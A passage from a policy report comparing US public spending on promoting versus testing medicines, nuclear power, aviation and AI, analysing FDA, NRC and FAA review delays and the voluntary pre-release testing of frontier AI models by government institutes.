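The FDA's early history shows that giving an agency a duty does not guarantee it more funding. A 1938 law required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, and the FDA received more than 6,000 applications in the first nine years. Yet at the start of the 1950s its staff and appropriations were still roughly at their 1938 levels, according to FDA Consumer's *The Story Of The Laws Behind The Labels* (1981), by the agency's historian Wallace Janssen.

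One likely reason is a change in drug law. The 1938 law let a company start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within a set period, usually 60 days, so a shortage of reviewers weakened the examination but did not delay the product. A 1962 law required the FDA to approve each drug. A shortage could then delay sales, which gave companies a reason to want a larger agency, and thirty years later they agreed to pay for one.

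The NRC is a better test because its workload has both risen and fallen. Febrizio and Warren put its staff at 2,735 in 2000, 3,976 in 2010 and 2,862 in 2019. Companies applied to build more than two dozen reactors between 2007 and 2009, then abandoned most of the plans. In 2018 the agency proposed cutting 149 full-time-equivalent staff, partly because a project to build two reactors in South Carolina had collapsed, according to ExchangeMonitor's *RadWaste Monitor Vol. 11 No. 7*. For FY2026 the NRC requested $15 million more in taxpayer funding, mainly to handle advanced reactor applications and related early work. Security work after the September 11 attacks also accounted for some of the staff growth before 2010.

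A duty to approve products seems to bring an agency more money mainly when its unfinished work delays a company or when it can charge for the work. Neither condition applies to CAISSI, because a developer can release its model without waiting for the center to finish testing it.

### Disasters

Medicines, nuclear power and aviation have all had famous disasters. AI has had serious incidents but nothing comparable, so this explanation also predicts that AI will have the highest ratio. It further predicts that testing budgets will jump after a disaster.

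#### Thalidomide

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children in 46 countries. It never went on sale in the United States, because the FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey would not approve it. The news broke on July 15, 1962, according to the FDA, and Congress passed a stricter drug law that October. The episode seems to have had a strong effect on the FDA's staff, which grew from 1,868 in 1960 to 4,496 in 1970.

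The effect looks much weaker in the yearly budgets, which come from the House Committee on Appropriations' *Departments of Labor, and Health, Education, and Welfare, and Related Agencies Appropriation* (1961) and the committee's 1962 and 1963 reports of the same title. At the time, fiscal years began in July.

| Fiscal year | FDA operating budget | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | $18.8 million | |
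| 1962 | $23.0 million | 22% |
| 1963 | $29.1 million | 26% |
| 1964, proposed by the committee | $35.8 million | 23% |

The budget was already growing by more than a fifth each year. In March 1962, four months before the news, the committee had recommended $28.3 million for FY1963, only $0.8 million less than the FDA eventually received. The committee cited the "events of the last year" when it proposed 635 new positions for FY1964, about half of them for work on drugs. But it also wrote that the FDA had never had the facilities to provide the protection the law promised.

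The growth in the FDA's budget began with a citizens' committee that reviewed the agency in 1955 and recommended tripling or quadrupling its funding within five to ten years. The budget was then about $5 million. It had reached the recommended level by FY1961 and was still growing quickly before thalidomide became news. The disaster may have prolonged the growth, but it did not start it or clearly speed it up.

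#### Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX

Spending on regulators of all kinds has grown in most decades, so an agency's growth after a disaster is weak evidence that the disaster caused it unless the growth exceeds the general trend. Febrizio and Warren's series makes this comparison possible.

| Agency and period | Change | Change for all federal regulators |
|---|---|---|
| FDA staff, 1960 to 1970 | +141% | +58% |
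| NRC staff, 1975 to 1980 | +58% | +20% |
| NRC staff, 1980 to 1990 | +1% | +4% |
| FAA safety spending, FY2019 to FY2020 | +9% | +8% |

The NRC started with 1,970 employees in January 1975 and had 3,114 full-time-equivalent staff in FY1980, the first budget year to begin after the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979. Some of that growth came before the accident, since Congress was already paying for more inspectors in FY1976. Over the next decade the staff barely changed. Spending rose from $378 million to $391 million but fell by about a third after inflation, while spending on all regulators rose by 18 percent. The published series gives agency figures only for every tenth year, so it could miss a brief peak in the early 1980s.

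The FAA's spending on safety regulation rose from $1,542 million in FY2019, the year of both 737 MAX crashes, to an estimated $1,684 million in FY2020. Appropriations acts, which use a narrower count, show a similar change. Congress raised aviation safety funding by 2 percent for FY2019, in a law passed between the two crashes, then by 5 percent in each of the next two years. By FY2025 this funding had risen from $1,337 million to $1,832 million, an increase of about 9 percent after inflation. These figures cover the whole safety organization, so spending on certification alone may have grown faster.

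Some shocks raise spending quickly. Federal regulatory staff grew from 173,057 in 2001 to 242,567 in 2003, largely because the government took over passenger screening at airports after September 11. After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, the budget of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, rose by more than $100 million in 2003, according to the Mercatus Center's *Regulatory Spending Soars*. In both cases Congress had passed laws that gave the regulators new work.

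Disasters have a clearer effect on laws than on budgets. The National Academies' *Challenges for the FDA* (2007) links the 1938 and 1962 drug laws to disasters. The first disaster killed more than 100 people who took an untested liquid medicine. The 1938 law brought the FDA many more applications but, for more than a decade, little extra money.

### The FDA's reputation

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that much of the FDA's power comes from what doctors, scientists, companies and politicians believe about it. An agency that these groups consider expert and protective can ask for more authority and money, and opposing it becomes politically risky.

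Thalidomide is Carpenter's central example. Kelsey repeatedly told the manufacturer that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day clock each time. When the harm in Europe became known, newspapers presented Kelsey as a hero and the FDA as the agency that had prevented the disaster in America. The trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive likewise writes that the refusal to approve the drug increased the agency's credibility.

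This account implies that a disaster helps an agency more if the agency saw the danger than if it missed it. The FDA's staff did grow much faster than other regulators' in the 1960s, while the NRC's stagnated after Three Mile Island and the FAA gained only modestly after the 737 MAX. But the FDA's rapid growth began before Kelsey became famous, and companies stopped ordering new reactors after Three Mile Island, which left the NRC with less work.

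The FDA's reputation did not secure its funding either. Its staff fell from 8,045 in 1980 to 7,764 in 1990. The staff was 19 percent larger in FY2006 than in FY1980, but user fees and other sources outside ordinary appropriations funded almost all of the increase, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration*, a history of the agency's budget. Carpenter's theory explains the FDA's authority over companies better than the size of its budget.

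### Organized beneficiaries

James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), classified policies by who gains and who pays:

| | A few pay | Many pay a little |
|---|---|---|
| **A few gain** | Interest-group politics | Client politics |
| **Many gain a little** | Entrepreneurial politics | Majoritarian politics |

Research grants are a case of what James Q. Wilson called client politics. A university that may lose a $10 million grant will lobby for it, while each taxpayer contributes too little to object. Safety rules usually involve what he called entrepreneurial politics, because companies bear the cost while millions of people each become slightly safer. Wilson thought such rules passed when a skilled advocate, often helped by a scandal, spoke for people who had not organized.

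If that pattern also holds for budgets, governments should spend more on promotion than on testing in every sector. They do so for medicines, nuclear power and AI, but not for aviation. The theory fits medicines best, since universities and patient groups campaign for NIH. The Congressional Research Service found that presidential administrations had been the main defenders of the FDA's budget, while organizations such as the Cato Institute wanted to limit the agency's authority and therefore its need for money.

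The long-term trend is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the FDA's budget grew faster than NIH's even though NIH's supporters were better organized throughout. NIH received $892 million in FY1963, about 31 times the FDA's operating budget. By FY2026 it received about 7 times the FDA's total budget. Company fees account for part of the change, and the FDA has also taken on other work, including regulating vaccines, which NIH handled until 1972. Even without fees, the ratio would have fallen by about half.

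Organized groups can also benefit from testing. Janssen recounts that before the 1906 food and drug law, food companies wanted one national standard because they had to make different products for different states. An aircraft maker cannot sell a new airliner until the FAA certifies it, so it benefits directly from a well-staffed certification office. Requiring approval before sale can therefore move testing from entrepreneurial toward interest-group politics, because companies that lose money from delays begin to want more examiners.

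Some AI companies support public testing even without such a duty. In October 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic were among more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofit groups that urged Congress to establish the AI Safety Institute in law. Wilson's theory does not predict such support from companies that bear the burden of regulation, but the institute's tests were voluntary and placed little burden on them. Their support doesn't show how they would respond to an examiner that could block a release.

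### Rivalry between countries

Governments probably spend more on promoting a technology when they see it as a contest with other countries. American officials describe AI as a contest with China, and they spoke of nuclear power in similar terms in the 1950s. In aviation, Boeing competes with Europe's Airbus and China's state-owned manufacturer. International competition has usually mattered less in medical research.

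The budgets mostly contradict this prediction. Medicines have by far the largest promotion budget. NASA's aeronautics budget has been flat since FY2023, and the administration wants to cut it. The $1.2 billion request for AI is smaller than the nuclear office's budget, so rivalry with China cannot explain why the AI ratio is so much higher than the nuclear one.

Rivalry can also raise testing budgets. Part of CAISSI's requested increase would pay for testing foreign models, and presenting the center as a way to compete with China may be one of the easier ways to get it funded.

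### Who pays for invention

A government that funds a lot of basic research will have a high ratio no matter how good its examiners are. Medicines fit this explanation well. NIH spends about $49 billion a year and the drug industry roughly $100 billion, so the public pays for about a third of their combined research. Aviation fits too, because manufacturers pay for most of the development of new airliners. Boeing alone spent about $3.8 billion on civil and military research and development in 2024, four times NASA's aeronautics budget.

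Nuclear power should have a high ratio because the government pays for much of the work on new reactor designs. But the ratio is high, at about 13:1, only when counting just the NRC's work on new reactors as testing.

The explanation does not hold for AI. Private investment in AI data centers is more than 80 times the federal request for promotion, so AI should have one of the lowest ratios of public promotion to public testing. Instead, it has the highest ratio of the four sectors because the government spends so little on testing.

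### Predictions and outcomes

In this table, a ratio above 10:1 is high and one below 2:1 is low. "Organized beneficiaries" refers to the simplest form of Wilson's account, in which promotion has the advantage in every sector.

| Explanation | Medicines | Nuclear power | Aviation | AI | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval duty | Low | Low | Low | High | 3 of 4 |
| Disasters | Low | Low | Low | High | 3 of 4 |
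| Organized beneficiaries | High | High | High | High | 2 of 4 |
| Rivalry | Low | High | High | High | 1 of 4 |
| Who pays for invention | High | High | Low | Low | 2 of 4 |
| **Actual ratio** | **High** | **Low** | **Low** | **High** | |

The scores are weak evidence. Someone flipping a coin to guess "high" or "low" would get at least three of the four right 31 percent of the time, and at least one of five such guessers would do so about 85 percent of the time. The scores also depend on the counting method. Counting only the NRC's work on new reactors would raise the score for "who pays for invention" to three and lower the score for "approval duty" to two.

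The three sectors with approval duties have also had disasters, so comparing sectors can't show which of the two explains the ratios. These sectors also have older agencies, so age could explain the pattern just as well. Only changes over time can help separate these causes. The size of the NRC's staff followed the number of applications more closely than it followed accidents, and the FDA's budget grew just as fast before thalidomide as after it. This evidence favors approval duties as the explanation, provided that delays are costly to companies or the agency can charge fees.

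None of these explanations fully accounts for all four cases by itself. Together, approval duties and public funding of invention can explain why AI gets so little money for testing and medicines get so much for research. But four cases provide little evidence for testing two explanations.

### Britain as a hard case

British law does not require approval for AI models, and Britain has had no AI disaster. Yet Britain plans to spend about three times as much on testing as the US administration has requested for CAISSI. This is the main reason Britain's ratio of promotion to testing is 13:1 and America's is 44:1.

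Canada and India also have no general approval duty for AI models, and their ratios are about 47:1 and 506:1. Not having this duty may make a small testing budget more likely, but governments can still choose how much to spend on testing from a wide range.

Political leadership accounts for Britain's start in AI testing better than any of the five explanations. In April 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on general-purpose AI models. The money was meant to build British capability as well as to make AI safe, so part of it was originally for promotion. Under its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, the taskforce concentrated on testing. That November Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Sunak and Hogarth resemble the advocates in Wilson's entrepreneurial politics, but Wilson's theory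 doesn't predict which country will produce such people.

Rivalry may have had a different effect in Britain, which cannot match American or Chinese spending on frontier models and might seek influence by testing them. But Canada is in a similar position and spends far less on its institute than Britain does.

Carpenter's theory of reputation may help explain why the British institute kept its funding after the Labour Party took office in 2024. By then it had hired researchers from leading AI companies and tested models before release without legal power to demand access. Reputation cannot explain the original £100 million, which the government committed before the institute existed, but it could matter more in later budgets. CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports, which makes it harder to build a reputation outside government.

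## Whether too few examiners delay drugs, reactors and aircraft

Hiring more examiners clearly sped up American drug approvals in the 1990s. It would have done much less for recent reactors, which lost more time to unfinished designs, fuel, financing and construction than to the regulator. The effect on airliners falls between the two. A shortage of examiners doesn't always cause delay, because staff facing a deadline can drop other work or examine applications less closely.

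### Why a small shortage can cause a long wait

Suppose one team reviews applications one at a time. On average, λ applications arrive each year, and the team could finish μ if it always had one to work on. The average time from arrival to decision is:

- Average time in years = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

With 11 applications a year, the formula gives these times:

| Reviews the team can finish in a year | Share of capacity in use | Average time to a decision |
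|---|---|---|
| 11.5 | 96% | 24 months |
| 12 | 92% | 12 months |
| 13 | 85% | 6 months |
| 14 | 79% | 4 months |
| 22 | 50% | 1.1 months |

When a team can complete 12 reviews a year, an application takes an average of 12 months, with one month in review and 11 waiting for the team to reach it. Enlarging the team by a sixth, so that it can complete 14 reviews a year, cuts the average time by two thirds.

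Delay rises so steeply near full capacity because a team cannot save unused time from quiet weeks for busy ones. If five extra applications arrive at once, a team that can finish one more application a year than it normally receives needs about five years to catch up, while a team that can finish three more needs about 20 months. If capacity is no greater than arrivals, the queue keeps growing.

The formula assumes that applications arrive at random but at a steady average rate, that the team takes them in order and that nobody withdraws. It also assumes that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly the same time, the 12-month average would fall to 6.5 months. The steep rise near full capacity carries over to the FDA and the NRC, but these numbers do not, because real agencies work on many applications at once and move urgent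 ones forward.

The formula covers only the time an application spends at the agency. An application can also stall while the company answers questions, repeats a test or looks for money, and hiring more examiners doesn't shorten those delays.

### What happened when drug companies began paying for reviewers

A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. The sudden increase in funding created a natural experiment. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, compared 321 drugs submitted before the law took effect with 341 submitted afterwards. They estimated how approval times were already changing and whether the trend became steeper under the law, adjusting for the type of disease, the drug's priority and whether the company was American.

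Approval times were already falling by about 1.7 percent a year. In the law's first five years they fell by a further 7.6 percent a year, and in the next five by a further 3.6 percent.

| Year | Average approval time with the law | Estimate without the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 24.2 months | 24.2 months |
| 1997 | 14.9 months | 22.3 months |
| 2002 | 14.2 months | 20.4 months |

By this estimate the law produced about 62 percent of the fall between 1991 and 2002, nearly all of it by 1997. The law barely changed the time companies spent on clinical development. That supports the finding, since fees that pay for reviewers should shorten reviews but not the trials before them.

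The law covered all new drugs at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, and the estimate is right only if the old trend would have continued without it. The law also added staff and deadlines at the same time. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) came closer to isolating the effect of staff by comparing review times for 843 applications, submitted between 1977 and 2000, with the number of staff the FDA had at the time. Each additional 100 staff was associated with reviews 3.3 months shorter.

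That rate cannot have held for long. The FDA's drug center grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. At 3.3 months saved per 100 people, that growth would have cut approval times by about 45 months, but approvals took only about 34 months on average in the early 1980s. The first additional reviewers must have saved much more time than later ones, as the queue formula predicts.

By the late 1990s, much of the remaining time was outside the reviewers' control. The FDA generally met its deadlines, but often by sending the company a list of defects to fix instead of approving the drug. Berndt and colleagues found that only 14 percent of standard drugs won approval within the 12-month review deadline in the law's first five years. Clinical development also typically takes two to four times as long as the FDA's review. The shortage of examiners was a serious limit on new drugs before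 1992, but hiring more could shorten only the review at the end of the process.

### Whether faster drug reviews were less safe

Faster approval gets good drugs to patients sooner, but it also harms those who take a bad one. In a 2005 article, Berndt and the same coauthors found no statistically significant difference in the share of drugs that companies withdrew for safety reasons before and after the fee law. But withdrawals are rare, so a study of a few hundred drugs could easily miss a real increase.

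Researchers from Harvard, Boston University, the City University of New York and the consumer group Public Citizen found a less favorable result, according to Pharma Manufacturing. Drugs approved after the law were more likely to leave the market or receive a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. Counting warnings gives researchers more cases, but more warnings can mean that the FDA has become better at finding problems or quicker to publicize them.

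#### Costs and benefits

In a 2008 article, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated the dollar value to patients and companies of having new drugs sooner, then subtracted the harm from drugs that later left the market. *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007), which summarizes this work, puts the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the loss from reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

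The loss estimate relied on reports that doctors, patients and companies sent to the FDA, but most cases are never reported. This undercount matters most for the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004 because it caused heart attacks. The reports suggested 1,349 deaths. David Graham and colleagues (2005) studied patients' records at Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider in California, and estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease across the United States. If 44 percent were fatal, as they assumed, between about 39,000 and 62,000 people died.

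Philipson and colleagues assumed that each person who died this way lost 16.2 years of life. Even the lower death toll would then mean about 627,000 lost years, 11 times their highest estimate for all the withdrawn drugs combined. Valued at $100,000 a year, with later years discounted heavily, the loss is about $32 billion, slightly more than the highest estimate of the law's benefits.

The favorable result for the fee law clearly depends on how one counts the victims of a single widely used drug, Vioxx. But Vioxx does not prove that the law did more harm than good. The loss counts against faster review only if a slower review would have kept the drug off the market, which nobody has shown, and an FDA official dismissed Graham's death toll as the product of a model.

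#### Approvals just before the deadline

Deadlines might also affect safety by rushing the last weeks of a review. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that 14 percent of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of others. After the FDA found errors in their data, the corrected figures were 15 percent of 88 drugs and 5 percent of 226, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's own records had also missed many. The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few drugs could noticeably change the result.

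A later study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), is most convincing on the timing of approvals. After the fee law, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when its deadline fell, as in the fourth. Before the law there was no such peak. The peak for standard drugs also moved when Congress and the FDA changed their deadline from 12 months to 10.

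The study compared the safety of drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with that of other drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. For the drugs approved near a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they considered clear errors in the data, allowed for other differences between the drugs, and found no robust or statistically significant link between approval near a deadline and these safety problems. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also criticized the first study.

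Drug regulators also rush without a formal deadline. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) studied approvals in the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea. Nearly 19 percent of approvals came in December, more than double the average for other months. These drugs had more serious side effects than similar drugs approved at other times, and the difference was larger in years when regulators had approved few drugs before December. They found no sign that December's drugs were more complicated or that American companies had timed their applications to get an easier review.

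Work by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn suggests that a heavy workload can reduce the quality of a review even if the decision comes on time. They could not measure how much patients gained from getting the drugs earlier, so their work doesn't show that slower approval would have been better overall. According to Psychiatric Times, they proposed relying more on staff and less on deadlines, which they expected to keep reviews equally fast without the added risk.

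Quick approval is also safer if someone studies the drug properly afterwards. The FDA can require companies to run these studies, but hundreds of the required studies of drugs and medical devices were behind schedule in 2026 (Hilzenrath, 2026, *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*).

### The FDA after the 2025 staff cuts

Layoffs, early retirements and resignations cut the staff of the FDA's drug center by 13 percent and of its biologics center by 14 percent between the end of June and the end of September 2025, according to BioCentury's *Quantifying the exodus at FDA*. The drug center lost 746 people in those three months and hired six.

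If the team in the queue example had a capacity of 14 reviews and lost 13 percent of it, the average time to a decision would rise from four months to about ten. The FDA's main decisions did not slow like this in 2025. Silverman (2026) reported in *Average Metrics In A Turbulent Year* that median review times matched the agency's goals. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026) reported that only two of the 53 novel drugs approved that year took more than 12 months after the FDA accepted the application, and that the agency had extended both reviews to study new data.

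Those 53 drugs exclude any that the FDA rejected or had not yet decided on. Analysts at the bank RBC Capital Markets found that in 2025 the agency missed 11 percent of its deadlines and rejected 15 percent of applications, up from the usual 4 percent or so and 10 percent, according to PharmaVoice. *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that the approval rate fell to 73 percent in the third quarter from an average of about 87 percent. A rejection can delay a drug by many months. The agency's leadership also changed, so the loss of staff is not the only possible reason for stricter decisions.

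The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for FY2025 lists all decisions on entirely new drugs as on time, but the agency had finished only 22 of the 69 reviews when the year ended. Delays appeared first in other work. The FDA blamed staff losses for late replies to companies whose trials it had halted, and for late reviews of plans to test whether patients and doctors could use a product correctly. It also postponed a workshop on drug manufacturing because the speakers had lost their jobs or left. Under a government hiring freeze, it made 17 of the 44 hires it had promised the industry for the year.

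Companies with early-stage drugs also noticed the change. In BioCentury's *FDA staffing exodus degrading oversight* (2025), eight leaders of companies and institutions said that the FDA's advice had become slower and worse, and that small companies suffered most. A company that waits three months for advice on a trial will start the trial later, but the FDA's review times will not include that delay when the drug reaches review years afterwards.

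During the 43-day government shutdown of October and November 2025, the FDA could not accept new drug applications that required a fee, because Congress had not authorized it to collect that year's fees. It kept working on applications already under review, using fees from earlier years. A company that was ready to apply on October 1 could lose six weeks, and having more reviewers would not have prevented that delay.

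The FDA has been slow to rebuild its staff. It announced that it was hiring for 1,050 positions (Fierce Biotech, *FDA says it's hiring more than 1,000 new staffers*), but it still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). That month it also appeared to have shelved a program that promised decisions on selected drugs within one or two months (Liu 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). When the number of reviewers is fixed, reviewing some drugs sooner makes the others wait longer.

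### Reactors

Reactors take a long time to design, finance and build, so the regulator's review is only one of several possible causes of delay. Four well-known American projects show how the other causes compare with it.

| Project | NRC review, from submission or acceptance | Other delays |
|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | 46 months, to the license in February 2012 | About seven years during construction |
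| NuScale's 50-megawatt design | 41 months, to technical approval in August 2020 | First customer canceled in 2023 as costs rose |
| NuScale's 77-megawatt design | 22 months, to approval in May 2025 | Still needed a customer to build it |
| TerraPower's plant, Wyoming | 21 months, to the construction permit in March 2026 | At least two years, for lack of fuel |

The NRC could not license the Vogtle reactors until it approved changes that their designer, Westinghouse, was still making to a design certified in 2006. The owners then expected the reactors to start in 2016 and 2017, but they started in 2023 and 2024, after problems with factory-made sections and Westinghouse's bankruptcy. An 18-month review would have saved the owners up to 28 months, about a third of the delay during construction.

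#### NuScale and TerraPower

NuScale's small reactor is a common example of slow and costly licensing. The company says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours preparing its first application. The NRC finished the technical review roughly on its own schedule, but took another 29 months to issue the rule certifying the design. More engineers would not have shortened that last step much, because it consisted of public comment, legal drafting and votes by the commissioners.

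In 2020, during the long review, the NRC's outside advisers warned that water with too little boron, which absorbs neutrons and slows the nuclear reaction, could flow into the core after certain accidents. NuScale changed the design, but the NRC still left three other technical questions for whoever applied to build a plant to resolve.

NuScale's first customer, a group of towns and public utilities in the western United States, canceled its planned plant in November 2023. The plant's estimated cost had risen from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, and too few members had agreed to buy the electricity. The group had also switched to the more powerful version of the reactor, which the NRC had not yet approved. Certifying the first version sooner would not have solved these problems. The NRC's review of the second version took about half as long as its review of the first, partly because it already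 knew the design.

TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a reactor cooled by liquid sodium. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission planned a 27-month review but finished its safety evaluation in 18 months, and the commissioners approved the construction permit three months later. TerraPower had already announced in December 2022 that the plant would be at least two years late because Russia was the only commercial supplier of the fuel it needed. The company still needs an operating license before it can start the reactor.

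Some applications stall because they are incomplete. In January 2022 the NRC rejected one from Oklo, another reactor company, because it lacked information about possible accidents and safety systems. More reviewers could have reached that decision sooner, but Oklo would still have needed to provide the missing information.

#### The 18-month limit

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on extending the life of existing ones within 12. The agency was shrinking at the same time, and the Financial Times reported that year that almost 200 people had left since January.

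TerraPower's review suggests that a smaller NRC can handle one high-priority application quickly, particularly if the company has discussed the design with NRC staff for years beforehand. It is much weaker evidence that the agency could handle ten at once. If applications rise faster than staff, the NRC will have to spend fewer hours on each, turn more away as incomplete or miss the time limit for reviews. Fewer hours need not mean weaker reviews if companies submit designs that the agency has already examined.

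Staff numbers therefore do not seem to have been the main limit on these projects, though they could become one if many companies apply at the same time. We don't yet know whether faster review makes reactors less safe, because no commercial reactor has operated after an 18-month review.

One risk is that the NRC will put off difficult questions to save time. Its rules let it leave some of them until the operating license review, when the company will already have spent billions of dollars on construction and any change will be expensive. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long criticized the NRC as too lenient, said the agency had rushed its evaluation of TerraPower.

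### Airliners

At the start of 2026 the FAA had still not certified three airliners that Boeing had planned to deliver by 2020: the 737-7, the 737-10 and the 777X. The first two are the smallest and largest versions of the 737 MAX. The 777X is a new version of Boeing's large long-distance aircraft.

The 777X shows how hard it is to separate the examiner's part of a delay from the manufacturer's. Boeing postponed the first delivery six times:

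| Announced | First delivery moved to | Main reasons Boeing gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 2021 | Engine problems |
| July 2020 | 2022 | The pandemic |
| January 2021 | Late 2023 | Stricter certification, weak demand |
| April 2022 | 2025 | Longer certification |
| October 2024 | 2026 | Faults found in flight tests, a strike |
| October 2025 | 2027 | Longer certification |

Certification was at least part of the reason for three of the six postponements, or about four of the seven years of delay. A shortage of FAA staff could have caused at most that much, because certification also took longer due to stricter rules after the two 737 MAX crashes and evidence that Boeing had not finished preparing.

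In May 2021, for example, the FAA refused to begin an important stage of flight testing because it considered the aircraft's design and data immature. It cited an incident in which a test aircraft had pitched without the pilots' command. The FAA allowed that stage to begin in July 2024. A month later, Boeing stopped flying its test aircraft because parts that attach the engines to the wings had failed.

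The last postponement is the best evidence for a shortage of examiners. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said in 2025 that the aircraft was performing well but that the company was behind on certification work. But each step needs documents from Boeing and a response from the FAA, and outsiders cannot easily tell which of the two is late.

It is also unclear whether a shortage of examiners delayed the 737-7. In September 2022 the FAA told Boeing that it had accepted fewer than 10 percent of the aircraft's system safety assessments, which analyze what happens if equipment fails. Another 70 percent were being reviewed or revised. More FAA engineers could have read the assessments sooner, but Boeing would still have had to correct them.

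A later delay, to Boeing's 737-7, was plainly due to the aircraft's design. In 2023 Boeing and the FAA warned that the system that keeps ice off the 737 MAX's engine inlets could overheat them if pilots left it on for more than five minutes in dry air. Pieces could then break off and hit the aircraft. Boeing asked the FAA to certify the 737-7 before it had a permanent fix, but withdrew the request in January 2024, after a panel blew out of another 737 MAX. Designing that fix took until at least 2025, and a larger FAA could have done little to speed up the work.

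The FAA has been short of engineers at other times. Until 2014 it kept a formal waiting list, which it called *sequencing*, for new certification projects it lacked the staff to begin. It then switched to starting every project but responding to some faster than others. This removed the visible queue, but work still had to wait when engineers were busy. The FAA's present backlog may hurt small manufacturers more than Boeing, because small manufacturers have fewer employees to whom the FAA has delegated certification work.

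Faster certification has done clearer harm in aviation than in nuclear power. The main example is the first 737 MAX, whose flight-control software the FAA did not understand, although the pace of the work was only one cause. The FAA also certified the 737-8 and 737-9, which have the same inlets as the 737-7, years before anyone reported the inlet hazard. Airlines kept flying those aircraft, with pilots told to switch off the anti-ice system in dry air, while the 737-7 was delayed until Boeing could redesign the inlet.

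## Whether evaluation capacity holds back the release of AI models

Unlike drugs, reactors and airliners, frontier AI models do not need a public body's approval before release in the United States, Britain or the EU. A shortage of testers therefore mainly limits what governments know about models before companies release them.

In June 2026 the US government held back one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Neither was waiting in a queue to be tested, but the lack of an agreed way to test new models seems to have contributed to OpenAI's delay.

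### The rules on release

| | Approval before release | Government access to models | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Not required | Voluntary | No law specific to AI, but officials have used export controls |
| United Kingdom | Not required | Voluntary | No law specific to frontier AI |
| European Union | Not required | Compulsory if the EU AI Office demands it | Office can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

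On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that an earlier version had allowed 90 days. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of early access and stated that it did not authorize compulsory licensing of new models. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, discussed with the legal publication Lawfare why the executive branch has no clear authority to make such vetting compulsory.

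On September 29 the White House announced a second order and an accord signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

In December the six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that these pledges are voluntary and include no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore keep its pledges and still release a model before the auditor had reported on it.

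Congress has not added an approval rule. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require independent audits and reports of serious incidents, and its requirements would vary with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

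### What government tests have changed

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST figures cited in a blog post, *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026). Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards, so that testers could see what a model could do if someone got past its safeguards. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. These counts don't measure how thorough the tests were.

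Testers have often had little time. When the American and British institutes examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, they called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days with new models, compared with months for GPT-4. The order's period of "up to" 30 days is generous by that standard, but a company can offer less.

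Testing a model well takes more than running a list of questions. IFP explains that testers have to try different tools and setups with a model to find its best performance. They must then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check, for example, whether it failed because a question was faulty.

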